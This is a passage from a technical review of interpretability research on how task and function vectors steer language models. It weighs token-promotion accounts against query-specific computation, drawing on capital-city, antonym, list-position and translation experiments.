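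Ding and colleagues also looked for answers that the model reached and then lost. They applied the logit lens after each layer and counted the prompts on which the right first token ranked highest in the whole vocabulary after at least one of the last 40% of layers, but not at the output. This happened on 10–58% of prompts in the multimodal settings and 15% on the 18 text tasks from Hendel and colleagues. With the trained vectors, the models output the right token on 73–95% of these prompts. The 15% may understate how often promotion could work on text, since a token can rank highest in its output space without ranking highest in the whole vocabulary.

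These results show what a boost could achieve, but they don't show that extracted task vectors work this way. Ding and colleagues' vectors come from training on labelled answers. The context vector also changes how the model processes the query, which a task vector injected at the last arrow can't do.

### Word arithmetic as a form of promotion

Long before task vectors, researchers knew that adding a fixed vector to one word's vector can give roughly the vector of a related word. In word2vec, an early method for representing words as vectors, the vector that takes "man" to "woman" also takes "king" roughly to "queen". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found something similar inside language models.

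The researchers applied the logit lens at each layer of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, as it answered questions with one demonstration. For a question about Poland's capital, "Poland" became the top token in the middle layers. At layer 19, "Warsaw" replaced it and remained the top token through the final layer. The MLP at layer 19 caused the switch by adding an output vector, which the researchers call o_city. When they added the same vector to a state that represented "China", the top token became "Beijing".

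At first sight this looks like query-specific computation, because one vector gives different capitals for different countries. But a token's score after the addition, leaving out the normalisation, is

w_t · (h + o) = w_t · h + w_t · o

The second term is the same for every query. If h represents "Poland" and already gives "Warsaw" a higher score than "Beijing", o_city only has to raise the scores of cities relative to those of countries. This kind of word arithmetic is direct promotion, and all the information about which city belongs to which country comes from h.

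In their main experiment, Merullo and colleagues tested how much a fixed addition can achieve. They wrote prompts that repeat random words and a country, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which lead the model to predict "China" but don't mention capitals. They then replaced the outputs of the last six MLPs with fixed vectors taken from a single example of the task. In those layers, only the attention heads could still respond to the particular query.

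| Task | Typical rank of the right answer, before → after | Right answer on top after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Country capitals | about 10th → 3rd | 21.3% |
| Upper case | about 5th before, and near the top after | 53.5% |
| Past tense (regular verbs) | about 7th → 3rd | 7.8% |

The right answer rose in the ranking on all three tasks, but it usually didn't reach the top for capitals or past tenses. The replacement had no real effect on about 37% of the country prompts. Sometimes the model named the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. These errors are likely if the vector promotes cities in general and the state for "Armenia" only weakly favours its capital.

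In GPT-J, Merullo and colleagues obtained strong results for converting words to upper case but weaker ones for capital cities and past tenses. They also found the mechanism only in one-to-one relations, and only where the model had to recall the answer from training. When the answer was already in the prompt, the MLPs mattered much less. Removing 24 MLP layers from the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM lowered accuracy by 73% on a task that required changing case, but by 17% on a version where it could copy the answer.

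Two later papers suggest that the arithmetic works better in selected parts of the state. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that much of a hidden state has nothing to do with meaning, and that arithmetic on meanings works only in a semantic subspace. It notes that the state for "boat" also contains information about the word's spelling, language and grammatical number. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) finds that in six models, the states of queries, separators and answers form distinct clusters in a three-dimensional subspace. A fixed step from the query cluster to the answer cluster would make the output look like an answer. Whether it is the right answer depends on how closely the arrangement of words in the two clusters matches.

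Word arithmetic could also be a later step in a process that a function vector starts. A function vector injected at layer 9 might cause an MLP many layers later to add a vector like o_city. If the MLP added the same vector for every country, this would be indirect promotion, and it would explain why function vectors work best in early and middle layers while Merullo and colleagues' vectors work best in late ones. No experiment described here tests that connection.

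### Why a fixed offset can't produce antonyms

Todd and colleagues use antonyms to argue that function vectors are not word offsets. Suppose that adding v turns the vector for any word into the vector for its opposite. If x stands for "hot" and y for "cold", then

x + v = y and y + v = x

Substituting the first equation into the second gives x + 2v = x, so v = 0. But then x = y, and "hot" and "cold" would be the same word. So no fixed offset can give antonyms in both directions. Yet function vectors often produce antonyms in GPT-J, and the states that Dong and colleagues injected into LLaMA 7B produced them in both directions.

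The argument excludes exact arithmetic on word vectors. Promotion needs less than that, because the right answer only has to score higher than the alternatives. It fails too, however, if the zero-shot model tends to repeat the query. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| Query | hot | cold |
|---|---|---|
| hot → | 5 | 4 |
| cold → | 4 | 5 |

To get the first antonym right, the vector has to raise "cold" by more than 1 point relative to "hot". To get the second right, it has to raise "hot" by more than 1 point relative to "cold". No fixed boost, uniform or not, can do both. The final normalisation doesn't help, because the same contradiction appears in the scores before division by s(x).

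GPT-J tends to repeat the query. Given "Sunday", "December" or "z" in a question-and-answer format, it answered with the same item. With a function vector for "next item" added at layer 9, it answered "Monday", "January" and "a", and with one for "previous item" it answered "Saturday", "November" and "y". If a single fixed offset turned each day of the week into the next, adding it seven times would lead back to the starting day, so the offset would again have to be zero.

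The corresponding argument against promotion works only if the model, without a vector, copies every item in a complete cycle. Promotion would then have to boost each next item more than the current one, which is impossible with fixed boosts because their differences add up to zero around the cycle. The published examples contain only single steps, and GPT-J already output "Tuesday" for "Monday" without a vector. The examples make promotion less plausible for these tasks but don't disprove it.

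The model could also produce antonyms by a simpler mechanism than working out the opposite of a word. A vector could make later layers suppress the query word while making adjectives in general more likely. If the query is "hot", the most likely remaining adjective may well be "cold". This isn't promotion as defined above, because the suppression depends on the query, but the model wouldn't need to represent the relation "opposite". It would then get antonyms right for much the same reason that it gets "cat" right in the "chat" example.

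### Rebuilding a vector from its tokens

Todd and colleagues tested promotion more directly by building new vectors with the same vocabulary projection as a function vector. If a vector works by promoting the tokens in its projection, another vector that promotes the same tokens should work as well. Their procedure in GPT-J was:

1. Take the vocabulary projection D(v_t) of the function vector v_t, which gives a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens.
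2. Keep the k most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. Call the result Q_tk.
3. Find a new vector by optimisation: v̂_tk = argmin over v of CE(Q_tk, D(v)), where CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions match.
4. Inject v̂_tk into zero-shot prompts in place of v_t.

They did this with the top 100 tokens and with the whole vocabulary. In the table, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target distribution and the one they obtained, and 0 means a perfect match.

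| Task | Original vector | Top 100 tokens | KL | All tokens | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 0.0033 | 39.6% | 0.0137 |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 0.0001 | 51.5% | 0.0053 |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 0.0002 | 29.0% | 0.0019 |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 0.0000 | 42.0% | 0.0056 |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 0.0052 | 6.8% | 0.0139 |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 0.0000 | 27.4% | 0.0145 |

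Four of the six vectors reconstructed using the top 100 tokens scored about 4–6%, close to GPT-J's average without any vector. The top tokens in a projection are therefore not enough to make a working vector for most of these tasks. Todd and colleagues conclude that function vectors contain necessary information beyond their top tokens, and they take this as evidence that the vectors do more than boost a set of words.

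The first conclusion follows from the data, but the second is less secure. For French, accuracy rose from 4.8% when the reconstruction used the top 100 tokens to 42.0% when it used the whole vocabulary, almost as high as with the original vector. The scores of the remaining tokens evidently contained what the first reconstruction lacked. This isn't surprising, since the top tokens for French are mostly nonsense and the possible answers are scattered across the rest of the vocabulary. A vector that matched only the top 100 would not promote French words even if the original did.

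Matching the full distribution creates a different problem, though this is an inference from the method and not a result in the paper. GPT-J's states have 4,096 entries, while the distribution has about 50,000 probabilities. An exact match would fix the differences between all the logits, which would normally be enough to determine the normalised vector completely. Normalisation removes only the vector's length and the average of its entries, so an exact reconstruction would point in essentially the same direction as the original but could be much longer or shorter.

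A vector in the original direction contains whatever the original contained, including any signal that directs later layers, so success with all tokens is not evidence that promoting output tokens explains the effect. A failure would not show that the missing information lies outside the vocabulary readout either, because nothing in the optimisation controls the vector's length, and a vector with the correct direction but an unsuitable length could fail when injected. The small remaining mismatch could also matter, since KL gives very little weight to tokens with tiny probabilities, and thousands of those could differ without raising it much.

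The results for capitals suggest that something besides vocabulary content affected the scores. Matching all tokens gave 29.0% accuracy, half that of matching only 100 tokens, although the full distribution contains more information. The standard deviations were 15.1 and 18.5 points, so part of the difference may be due to chance. Rescaling every reconstructed vector to the length of the original before injection would remove differences in length as a possible cause.

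The capitals result is also some evidence for promotion. The top tokens for this task are cities, so the top-100 reconstruction promoted many possible answers, and it retained 70% of the original vector's accuracy. Plurals, whose top tokens are also possible answers, had the second-highest share at 50%. Promotion may account for much of the effect on these tasks, even though matching the top tokens fails on other tasks.

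### Changes in order within the output space

The gap prediction allows a more direct test using Todd and colleagues' log-probability measurements, because subtracting one token's change in log-probability from another's gives the change in the gap between their logits.

For the capitals vector, the researchers list changes for Syria as well as South Africa.

| Token | Change for "South Africa" | Change for "Syria" |
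|---|---|---|
| London | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| Moscow | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| Paris | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| Bangkok | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| Pret (for Pretoria) | +4.7 | not among the five largest |
| Damascus | not among the five largest | +4.9 |

The four unrelated cities behave almost as promotion predicts. "London" gained 1.0 relative to "Bangkok" when the query was South Africa and 0.9 when it was Syria, and its gains relative to "Paris" and "Moscow" were also similar for both countries. Apart from a shift common to all four cities, the vector seems to boost each one by an amount that barely depends on the query.

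"Pret" doesn't follow the pattern. It gained 3.4 points on "London" for South Africa but at most 1.6 for Syria, where the fifth-largest increase was 3.8. If promotion explained the gain for South Africa, "Pret" should have gained about as much for Syria. Its log-probability there would then have risen by roughly 5.6, putting it above "Damascus" at the top of the list. Something about the query must have affected how much the vector raised each capital.

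Rescaling could account for part of the discrepancy. If injection made the final state a quarter shorter, every existing gap between logits would grow by a third, and a 6-point lead of "Pret" over "London" for South Africa would become 8 points. Ruling this out would require multiplying the logits by s(x) before comparing them. These are also chosen examples from one model, but they are still better evidence of query-specific computation than top-1 accuracy, because a fixed boost alone can't produce the difference they show.

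Changes in probability are less useful for this purpose. Ding and colleagues report that the same two trained vectors promote colours for questions about colours and sports for questions about sports. On average, 95.9% of the five most promoted tokens in each category began a correct answer to some question in that category. But they measured promotion as the increase in probability, and a uniform boost to all answers would also add the most probability to colours on a colour question, because the model already ranks colours above sports there.

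Their rank measurement is more informative. With the context vector alone, the right answer ranked first among the task answers on 10 percentage points more of the prompts in VQAv2 and 14 points more in OK-VQA. Promoting all the tokens in the output space equally could not have changed their order. Yet the model generated the right answer on only 0.3% and 10.5% of prompts, because without the readout vector it usually didn't produce an answer at all. The readout vector changed the final state in mostly the same way for all prompts, whereas the context vector's effect varied between prompts from the middle layers on.

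The yes/no questions in VQAv2 provide a simple test. With the readout vector alone, Idefics2 answered "yes" to 45% of the questions whose correct answer was "no". Adding the context vector lowered this to 26%, while the share of "yes" answers stayed near 80% on questions whose correct answer was "yes". A fixed preference for "no" would normally have reduced "yes" answers on both kinds of question. The context vector also made the model depend more on the image. Swapping in an image from another question raised the loss on the original answer more with the context vector than without it.

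#### The same query with two different answers

Another comparison by Ding and colleagues is especially hard to explain by promotion. In one text task the model has to return the first item of a list, and in another the last item, with the same 200 test prompts used for both. All five language models answered both tasks correctly on every prompt with the vectors trained for each task, but on at most 2.5% of prompts without them.

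Picking the first item and picking the last item have the same output space, so boosting every output token equally would give the same answer in both tasks. Unequal boosts can't explain both tasks either. If one list starts with a and ends with c, and another has those items the other way round, a fixed set of boosts can pick the first item from both lists only if a's zero-shot score minus c's is higher in "a … c" than in "c … a". Another fixed set can pick the last item from both only if that difference is lower in "a … c". The zero-shot scores are the same in both tasks, so these conditions can't both hold. Provided that the test lists include some pairs of items in both orders, the trained vectors must have caused query-specific computation in at least one of the tasks.

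The same models also gave both the "-ing" form and the past tense of a verb when the test prompts for those tasks were the same. Promotion could explain this result, by contrast, because the two tasks have different output spaces and each vector could make one verb form more likely.

Todd and colleagues provide related evidence from extracted vectors. They combined three function vectors in GPT-J to make a fourth:

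Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

First-Capital should produce "Rome" from the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", and Last-Capital should produce "Paris". The combined vector reached 60% accuracy on Last-Capital, compared with 15% for the vector extracted from that task and 32% with ten demonstrations in the prompt. If the vectors only promoted output words, the combined vector would work no differently from First-Capital, because Last-Copy and First-Copy would promote the same words and subtracting one from the other would cancel the boosts.

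This suggests that the difference between Last-Copy and First-Copy specifies which item to use. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had injected the First-Capital vector alone and counted how often it produced the last country's capital. GPT-J might favour the most recent country anyway, in which case boosting capitals would often produce "Paris". The method was also unreliable. The combined vector for Last-Capital reached 94% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 but only 37% in the 13-billion-parameter version, and the one for translating the last item into French reached only 6% in GPT-J.

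## Translation: choosing the output language and preserving meaning

To translate "The cat is asleep" into French, a model has to write in French and keep the meaning of the English sentence. It can meet one requirement without the other. "Il pleut" (it's raining) is French but has the wrong meaning, while the Spanish "El gato duerme" has the right meaning in the wrong language. Ordinary prompts can't be used to tell which requirement a task vector conveys, because every correct demonstration meets both.

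Few other tasks separate meaning from output space as cleanly as translation. The right answer to a question about capitals is always a capital, so it lies in the output space. When the task is to translate into French, an answer can have the right meaning and still lie outside the output space, as the Spanish sentence "El gato duerme" does. A vector that only promotes French words might lead to "Il pleut", which has the wrong meaning, but not to the Spanish sentence.

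Translating whole sentences is also a harder test of promotion than translating single words, because a uniform boost to French words would have to make the right word the top prediction at every step.

### Two corruptions of a translation prompt

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for choosing the output language and those responsible for preserving meaning. They tested models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama families on translation between English and ten other languages, including French, Chinese, Swahili and Wolof. The text came from FLORES-200, a dataset with the same sentences in over 200 languages. The prompts contained five demonstrations labeled "Q" and "A" but no instructions, so the model had to infer the task.

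The researchers corrupted these prompts in two ways. For English to French, the demonstrations looked like this:

| Prompt | Outputs in the demonstrations | Shows the target language | Shows that meaning must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct French translations | Yes | Yes |
| Language corruption | Correct translations into other languages, such as Hindi and Russian | No | Yes |
| Translation corruption | Unrelated French sentences | Yes | No |

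They then scored every head as follows.

1. Take the reference translation y of the query and feed its first i tokens to the model after both the clean prompt c and the corrupted prompt c̃.
2. Compare the model's two predictions for the next token, and choose the position where they differ most: i* = argmax over i of KL( P(· | c, y_<i) ‖ P(· | c̃, y_<i) ).
3. Patch each head at that position as in the selection of heads for a function vector, but score it by the rise in the correct token's log-probability: Δ = log p(y_i* | c̃, patched) − log p(y_i* | c̃).

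Step 2 addresses a problem that arises only when answers are longer than one word. After "Peu après le début", the text already indicates that the output is French, so the demonstrations may have little influence on the language of the next word. In Gemma 3 4B, using the first token instead identified the same top two language heads. The choice of position made more difference in smaller models.

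The researchers use the name "language heads" for heads that score high under the language corruption, and "translation heads" for those that score high under the translation corruption. Only five to ten heads of each type stood out, less than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same in every translation direction. A single demonstration was enough to identify them.

The researchers compared the two groups by taking the top 5% of heads for each and computing the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. In Gemma 3 12B it was 0.13, which means that about 23% of the heads in each group also belong to the other. Two random groups of this size would share about 5%, so the groups are mostly separate but overlap more than chance would predict.

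### Adding one kind of head

Lasnier and colleagues next tested whether these heads could make the model translate without demonstrations or instructions. They averaged each selected head's output over clean prompts. Unlike with a function vector, they then added each average at the head's own layer, for every token the model generated.

With 1% of heads from each group, Gemma 3 12B translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. Its translations from English averaged 34.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compare this with 37.5 for prompts with five demonstrations, but that score appears to average translations from and into English, so the two may not be directly comparable.

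Steering with only one group gave much lower scores. The researchers illustrate the failures with five sentences that Gemma 3 12B should have translated into French:

| Subject of the English sentence | Translation heads only | Language heads only |
|---|---|---|
| A British naval blockade | French translation | "Vrai" (true) |
| A target for carbon emissions | Chinese translation | French translation |
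| Cuts based on economic output | Chinese translation | French translation |
| India's response to an outbreak | Spanish translation | French translation |
| Simon's work before *The Simpsons* | French translation | "Vrai" |

With translation heads alone, the model preserved the meaning every time but wrote in French only twice. These vectors came from prompts whose outputs were all French, yet they made the model translate the particular query into Chinese or Spanish, which promoting French words can't explain.

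The results with language heads support promotion more than the researchers' summary suggests. Three of these five outputs are good translations, although the researchers describe language steering as often failing to translate. If the model was already likely to restate the English sentence, pushing it towards French could be enough to produce a translation. If it was likely to answer "True", the same push would give "Vrai". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

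The translation heads might also follow a simpler rule than "say the same thing". For example, they could make the model copy the source sentence while making the source language less likely, so the model would have to express the content in another language. This would still be query-specific computation, because the words to copy depend on the query, but the vector would not need to represent equivalence of meaning.

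### Removing one kind of head

Lasnier and colleagues tested whether the model normally needs these heads by setting the heads' outputs to zero while the model followed an explicit instruction to translate. The effects in Gemma 3 12B depended on the direction of translation.

| Ablated heads | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Quality collapses, and the model mixes languages | Quality declines gradually, and the output stays in English |
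| Translation heads | Quality declines more gradually, with poor translations and repeated source text | Quality drops sharply, but the output stays in English |

Removing as few as 1% of the heads had a substantial effect, and removing random heads did less damage. In one example without language heads, the output began in French, switched to Spanish at "dióxido de carbono" and finished by copying the English source. This fits the idea that English is the model's default language and that language heads override it. Language heads matter less when the target is already English.

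This default could help explain Da Silva and colleagues' finding that function vectors needed more heads to translate from English than into it. A vector that carries little information about the target language may work reasonably well for translation into English, while translation into French requires something to move the model away from English.

Loss of language and loss of meaning partly overlap. Removing translation heads can also affect language choice, because the model may repeat the English source, which preserves the meaning but is in the wrong language. In another example, the model without language heads wrote a general paragraph in English about the scientific method instead of translating a sentence about it, so both the language and the content were wrong.

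### Reusing vectors across languages

If translation heads carry an instruction to preserve meaning, their vectors should also work for other target languages. Lasnier and colleagues tested this by combining language vectors from one translation direction with translation-head vectors, which they call equivalence vectors, from another. For example, they could combine language vectors for French with equivalence vectors from English–Hindi prompts. In Gemma 3 12B, translation quality usually stayed about the same as when both came from the same direction. Wolof was an exception, probably because the model is poor at Wolof.

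This result addresses a possible problem in the steering experiment. Both kinds of vectors are averages over clean prompts, so a translation head could also carry information about the target language. If that information strongly affected the output, replacing French equivalence vectors with Hindi ones should have made French translation worse.

For the top translation head, vectors from different translation directions had cosine similarities of about 0.7–0.9 with each other, compared with a baseline near zero for their similarity to the head's average output on ordinary text. For the top language head, similarity was high when the target language was the same and usually close to that baseline otherwise. The exceptions were mostly related languages or ones with similar scripts, such as Spanish and Portuguese, or Chinese and Japanese. Equivalence vectors were somewhat more similar, around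 0.9, when their translation directions shared a source or target language, so they probably retain some information about language.

Vocabulary projections also differ between language heads and translation heads. In Gemma 3 4B, the top language head for French gives "French", "à", "pour", "Quebec" and "France". The top translation head gives a mixture of scripts and unrelated words, including "Pérez", "Pokémon" and pieces of Russian. In the smallest Gemma model, both lists look like noise.

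The language lists fit promotion well for French, but less well for Swahili. The Swahili list in Gemma 3 4B is mostly English words connected with Africa, such as "Tanzania", "Kenya" and "Rwanda". Directly making those words more likely wouldn't make a model write in Swahili. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the list is mostly Japanese, Indonesian and Polish fragments. Later layers may use such a vector to boost Swahili words, which would be indirect promotion, but the lists don't show that this happens.

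#### Function vectors from one language pair

Function vectors for single words show a similar transfer. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, extracted separate vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs. They then injected each vector into zero-shot runs on 120 other English words and measured

Δrank = rank of the correct token without the vector − rank with it

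for translations into ten languages. The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model. The correct translation moved up the ranking in all ten languages, especially after injection in the middle layers. The largest gains were for Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, where the correct tokens started much lower.

For the query "password", the tokens whose probability rose most in Llama included the Spanish "contraseña", the Chinese "密码" and the Czech "heslo". For "fridge", the top tokens in Gemma included the German "Kühlschrank", the French "réfrigérateur" and the Chinese "冰箱". Neither Czech nor Chinese was the target language of any of the vectors. In these models, a vector from English–French examples must therefore do more than boost French words.

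These measurements don't rule out a broader kind of promotion, in which a vector adds the same amount to the logit of every non-English word. For "fridge", "Kühlschrank" would then move up the ranking, and it would gain more probability than other German words if the model already considered it more likely. Correct translations in every other foreign language would improve in the same way. However, the lists are evidence against a boost that leaves out English altogether, because they also contain English words such as "laptop" for "notebook" and "eatery" for "restaurant".

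A better rank doesn't guarantee a correct translation either. Laiyk and colleagues point out that a token moving from 10,000th to 5,000th place counts as a large improvement. Related languages can also share the first tokens of their words, such as "cons" for "consulate", so boosting one language may raise another's score. The vectors also worked for languages with different scripts, where this is less of a problem.

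The mixture of languages may help explain why the English–French function vector in Adler and colleagues' comparison failed completely in Gemma 2 2B, one of the models that Laiyk and colleagues tested. If the vector starts translation but doesn't specify French strongly enough, the model's top prediction could be a word in another language, which would count as an error. But Todd and colleagues' French vector often worked in GPT-J, so some function vectors must carry enough information to select the language.

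Laiyk and colleagues also removed the function vector's direction from the residual stream. With u as the vector scaled to length 1, they replaced each state h with

h − α(h · u)u

so that α = 1 removes all of the component along u. Correct translations moved down the ranking, including in languages other than the one used to extract the vector. Performance on general tests hardly changed, although one score in Gemma fell by three percentage points, slightly more than the one or two points mentioned in the text. The direction therefore seems to matter specifically for translation. It isn't simply a generally useful part of the state.

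Shared heads probably explain part of the transfer. The researchers selected ten heads for each translation direction, and all directions had eight of them in common in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya.

### Changing language and concept separately

A model's state can acquire the output language before it acquires the content of the answer. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Separating Tongue from Thought* by copying states between two translation prompts in Llama 2 7B. One prompt was for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other was for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Both had five demonstrations.

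The researchers copied the final-position state from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and checked which word became most likely:

| Layer of the copied state | Predicted word |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to about 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| About 16 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the copied state changed the language but not the concept. The later layers must have taken "lemon" from the second prompt and expressed it in the language indicated by the copied state. The results were averages over 200 pairs of prompts, and the researchers made sure the words they compared had different first tokens.

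Dumas and colleagues suggest that the state may contain a function vector for the output language. Their experiment can't show whether it also contains an instruction to translate, because both prompts ask for a translation. The order may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work by Fierro and colleagues that found the opposite order in factual recall.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the concept but kept the output language. They used prompts in several languages that all asked for "book", and collected the states at the last token of the word to be translated. They averaged these states at each layer and inserted the averages at the position of "lemon" in the French–Chinese prompt, from a chosen layer onwards. When they started in the first half of the layers, the model produced the Chinese word for "book".

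Averaging the states across languages worked better than using a state from a single language. If the model represented "book" in a completely different way for each language, averaging should have blurred the concept. The researchers found similar results in six other models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They conclude that these models can represent a concept separately from its language, so a vector could select French without also representing every French word.

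#### Language as a direction

Several other studies have changed the output language with simple interventions. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) reports that changing a small set of entries in the hidden state can switch the language while preserving the content. Finding these entries takes as few as 50 sentences and no training.

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered small Qwen and Llama models along directions in which their internal states vary between languages. This switched the output from English to Chinese or Spanish, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Steering toward Chinese worked best in later layers, while steering toward Spanish also worked in earlier ones. When Srivastav removed the language signal, the models returned to English regardless of the prompt's language. This agrees with what Lasnier and colleagues saw when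 they removed language heads.

The most direct evidence that promotion can select a language comes from *Perturbation Probing* (2026). Its language direction is a difference between unembedding entries:

d = W_U[Chinese] − W_U[English]

The vector d is constructed so that adding it to the final state raises the scores of Chinese tokens relative to English ones. Injecting d into the residual stream at strengths above about 30 made the model answer English prompts in Chinese. We would expect such a threshold if d works by promoting Chinese tokens, because the output changes only when their scores exceed those of English tokens.

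Injecting at an earlier layer also affects the layers that follow, so this doesn't establish that the direct path accounts for the whole effect. Between layers 10 and 15, the output sometimes mixed the languages, and at layer 12 the model started answering about Belgium. The same paper argues that a single direction is enough for language choice but not for mathematics, code or factual recall.

### Features that start a translation

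A model can also fail to translate because it never starts the task. *Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study this. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The one for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features per layer.

The researchers ran the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 98 English–Chinese examples and found 1,004 features that were active in most of them. They kept the 45 whose effects on the hidden state pointed in nearly the same direction. Doubling the activation of one such feature, in layer 12, had these effects on translation from English:

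| Target language | Unfaithful translations, before → after | COMET score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.2% → 10.4% | 73.6 → 78.0 |
| Japanese | 30.8% → 17.9% | 44.8 → 47.6 |
| Russian | 29.5% → 16.4% | 54.4 → 55.6 |
| Arabic | 42.5% → 29.5% | 40.5 → 42.0 |

COMET measures translation quality automatically, and another language model judged whether translations were faithful. The feature came from Chinese examples but helped with all four target languages, so it can't just select Chinese as the output language. Setting a group of similar features in layer 25 to zero raised the rate of unfaithful translations by 48 percentage points.

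Doubling the feature also made the model more likely to write introductory words such as "Translation:" or "Arabic:". For Arabic, the share of outputs with such words rose from 46.4% to 77.1%. Wu and colleagues argue that these words commit the model to translating and so keep it from doing something else.

If so, the feature makes words that aren't part of the translation more likely, and those words then become context for the rest of the output. The earlier hypotheses don't cover this kind of promotion. The feature's effect on meaning could come entirely from having "Translation:" in the text. But the feature might also improve translation directly and make an introduction more likely as a side effect. Adding the introduction without amplifying the feature, or amplifying the feature while blocking the introduction, would help distinguish these possibilities.

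The measure of unfaithfulness counts output in an unexpected language, refusal to translate and repetition of the source, as well as changes in content. The feature could therefore reduce the error rate without making the model better at preserving meaning. The feature also comes from prompts with instructions, so researchers would have to check whether task vectors from demonstrations activate it too.

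### Heads that carry the source text

To preserve meaning, the model must move information about the source sentence to the position where it writes the answer. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (September 2026), Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues looked for attention heads that affect this step. They proposed that language models translate by turning the source into features that aren't specific to any one language or task, then generating the target text from those features.

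They kept the demonstrations and the target language fixed and changed only the source sentence. For a correct translation r, they measured the preference

M = log p(r | matching source) − log p(r | different source)

They then estimated how much each head's output at the prompt's final colon contributed to M. This method finds heads that carry information about a particular source sentence. The two corruptions by Lasnier and colleagues instead change the demonstrations and keep the query, so they find heads that help specify the task.

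In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest heads were in layers 13 and 14, near the middle of the model. Many of them were among the most influential for all 56 translation directions between eight languages. Removing the top ten reduced BLEU for every target language about twice as much as removing random heads from the same layers did. The results were similar in Aya 23 8B, another multilingual model.

The same heads also contributed to a task in a single language. Removing them made the models worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers on GlobalMMLU, a multilingual set of multiple-choice questions, and the effect was again larger than for random heads. Their role in grammar is much less clear. On MultiBLiMP, which compares grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, removing them lowered the models' preference for the grammatical sentence by 0.092 in Llama and 0.026 in Aya. Removing random heads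 lowered it by 0.069 in Llama and 0.045 in Aya, so in Aya random heads had the larger effect.

This is compatible with Laiyk and colleagues' ablation, which hardly affected performance on MMLU questions in German, Spanish and French. They removed the direction that starts translation, which isn't needed to answer those questions. Brinton and colleagues removed heads that carry the source content, and answering a question also requires content from the prompt. The measures differ too, since a model can become less confident in an answer without getting more questions wrong.

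Two other results support a shared representation, though less directly. Brinton and colleagues predicted BLEU from a model's GlobalMMLU scores in the source and target languages. These scores explained 74% of the variation in BLEU for Llama and 51% for Aya, and adding an interaction between them barely improved the prediction. They also trained Llama on mostly Xhosa text with no paired translations. Its score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.8 to 24.8, close to the 24.9 it reached after training on paired sentences. A model may need to learn the language more than it needs examples of that translation direction. These results don't show that translation has no mechanism of its own, and the researchers don't claim that they do.

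### Do words and sentences give the same result?

Many of the apparent disagreements between studies come from what they change when they look for important heads.

| Study | What differs between the compared prompts | What the selected heads should carry |
|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues, language corruption | Languages of the demonstrations' outputs | The target language |
| Lasnier and colleagues, translation corruption | Whether the demonstrations' outputs match their inputs in meaning | The demand to preserve meaning |
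| Laiyk and colleagues | Pairing of source and target words in the demonstrations | The demand to translate |
| Brinton and colleagues | The source sentence | The content of the query |

Laiyk and colleagues shuffled the translations among the demonstrations, which leaves the target language visible. The translation corruption for sentences is similar, and both methods produced vectors that work across languages. The word-level and sentence-level results therefore both indicate that the demand to translate is at least partly independent of the target language.

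In *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied single-word translation in Llama 2 7B and found a different set of heads. They reported that the important heads for two translation directions overlapped by more than 60% when the directions shared a source or target language, and by more than 70% when one was the reverse of the other. Lasnier and colleagues later applied their own method to the same model and found that four of Zhang and colleagues' top five heads for English–Chinese were language heads. It makes sense that Zhang and colleagues mostly found heads that select the language, because their method altered the instruction or removed the name of the target language.

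The remaining head in the top five, which Zhang and colleagues ranked first, had almost no effect in the sentence-level test. It is in the last layer, so it can affect the output only directly or through the final MLP. It may carry the specific word that the model should output. Lasnier and colleagues would miss such a head because they patch in average outputs, which dilute any single answer.

In translation, promotion explains well how a vector selects the output language. Language vectors differ by target language, often project to words from or about that language, and have much the same effect as a direction built from the unembedding. For some languages, such as Swahili, later layers probably have to produce the boost to that language's words.

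Promoting one output language doesn't explain how the model preserves meaning. Vectors from French examples can lead to accurate translations into Chinese or Spanish, and equivalence vectors from other languages can support translation into French. The evidence is better for sentences than for words, because a general boost to foreign words could improve the rank of "Kühlschrank" for "fridge". Such a boost would be much less likely to produce an accurate Chinese translation of a whole sentence, unless the model was already set to restate it.

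## What later layers do with an injected vector

A vector injected early in a model passes through more layers than one injected near the end, so comparing injections at different depths gives a first indication of whether the later layers matter. When Todd and colleagues added function vectors to zero-shot runs at one layer at a time, accuracy was highest for early and middle layers and fell sharply for late ones. They found this pattern across tasks and model families, in models with 6 to 70 billion parameters.

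Direct promotion predicts a flat curve instead, because the vector v then contributes

w_t · v / s′(x)
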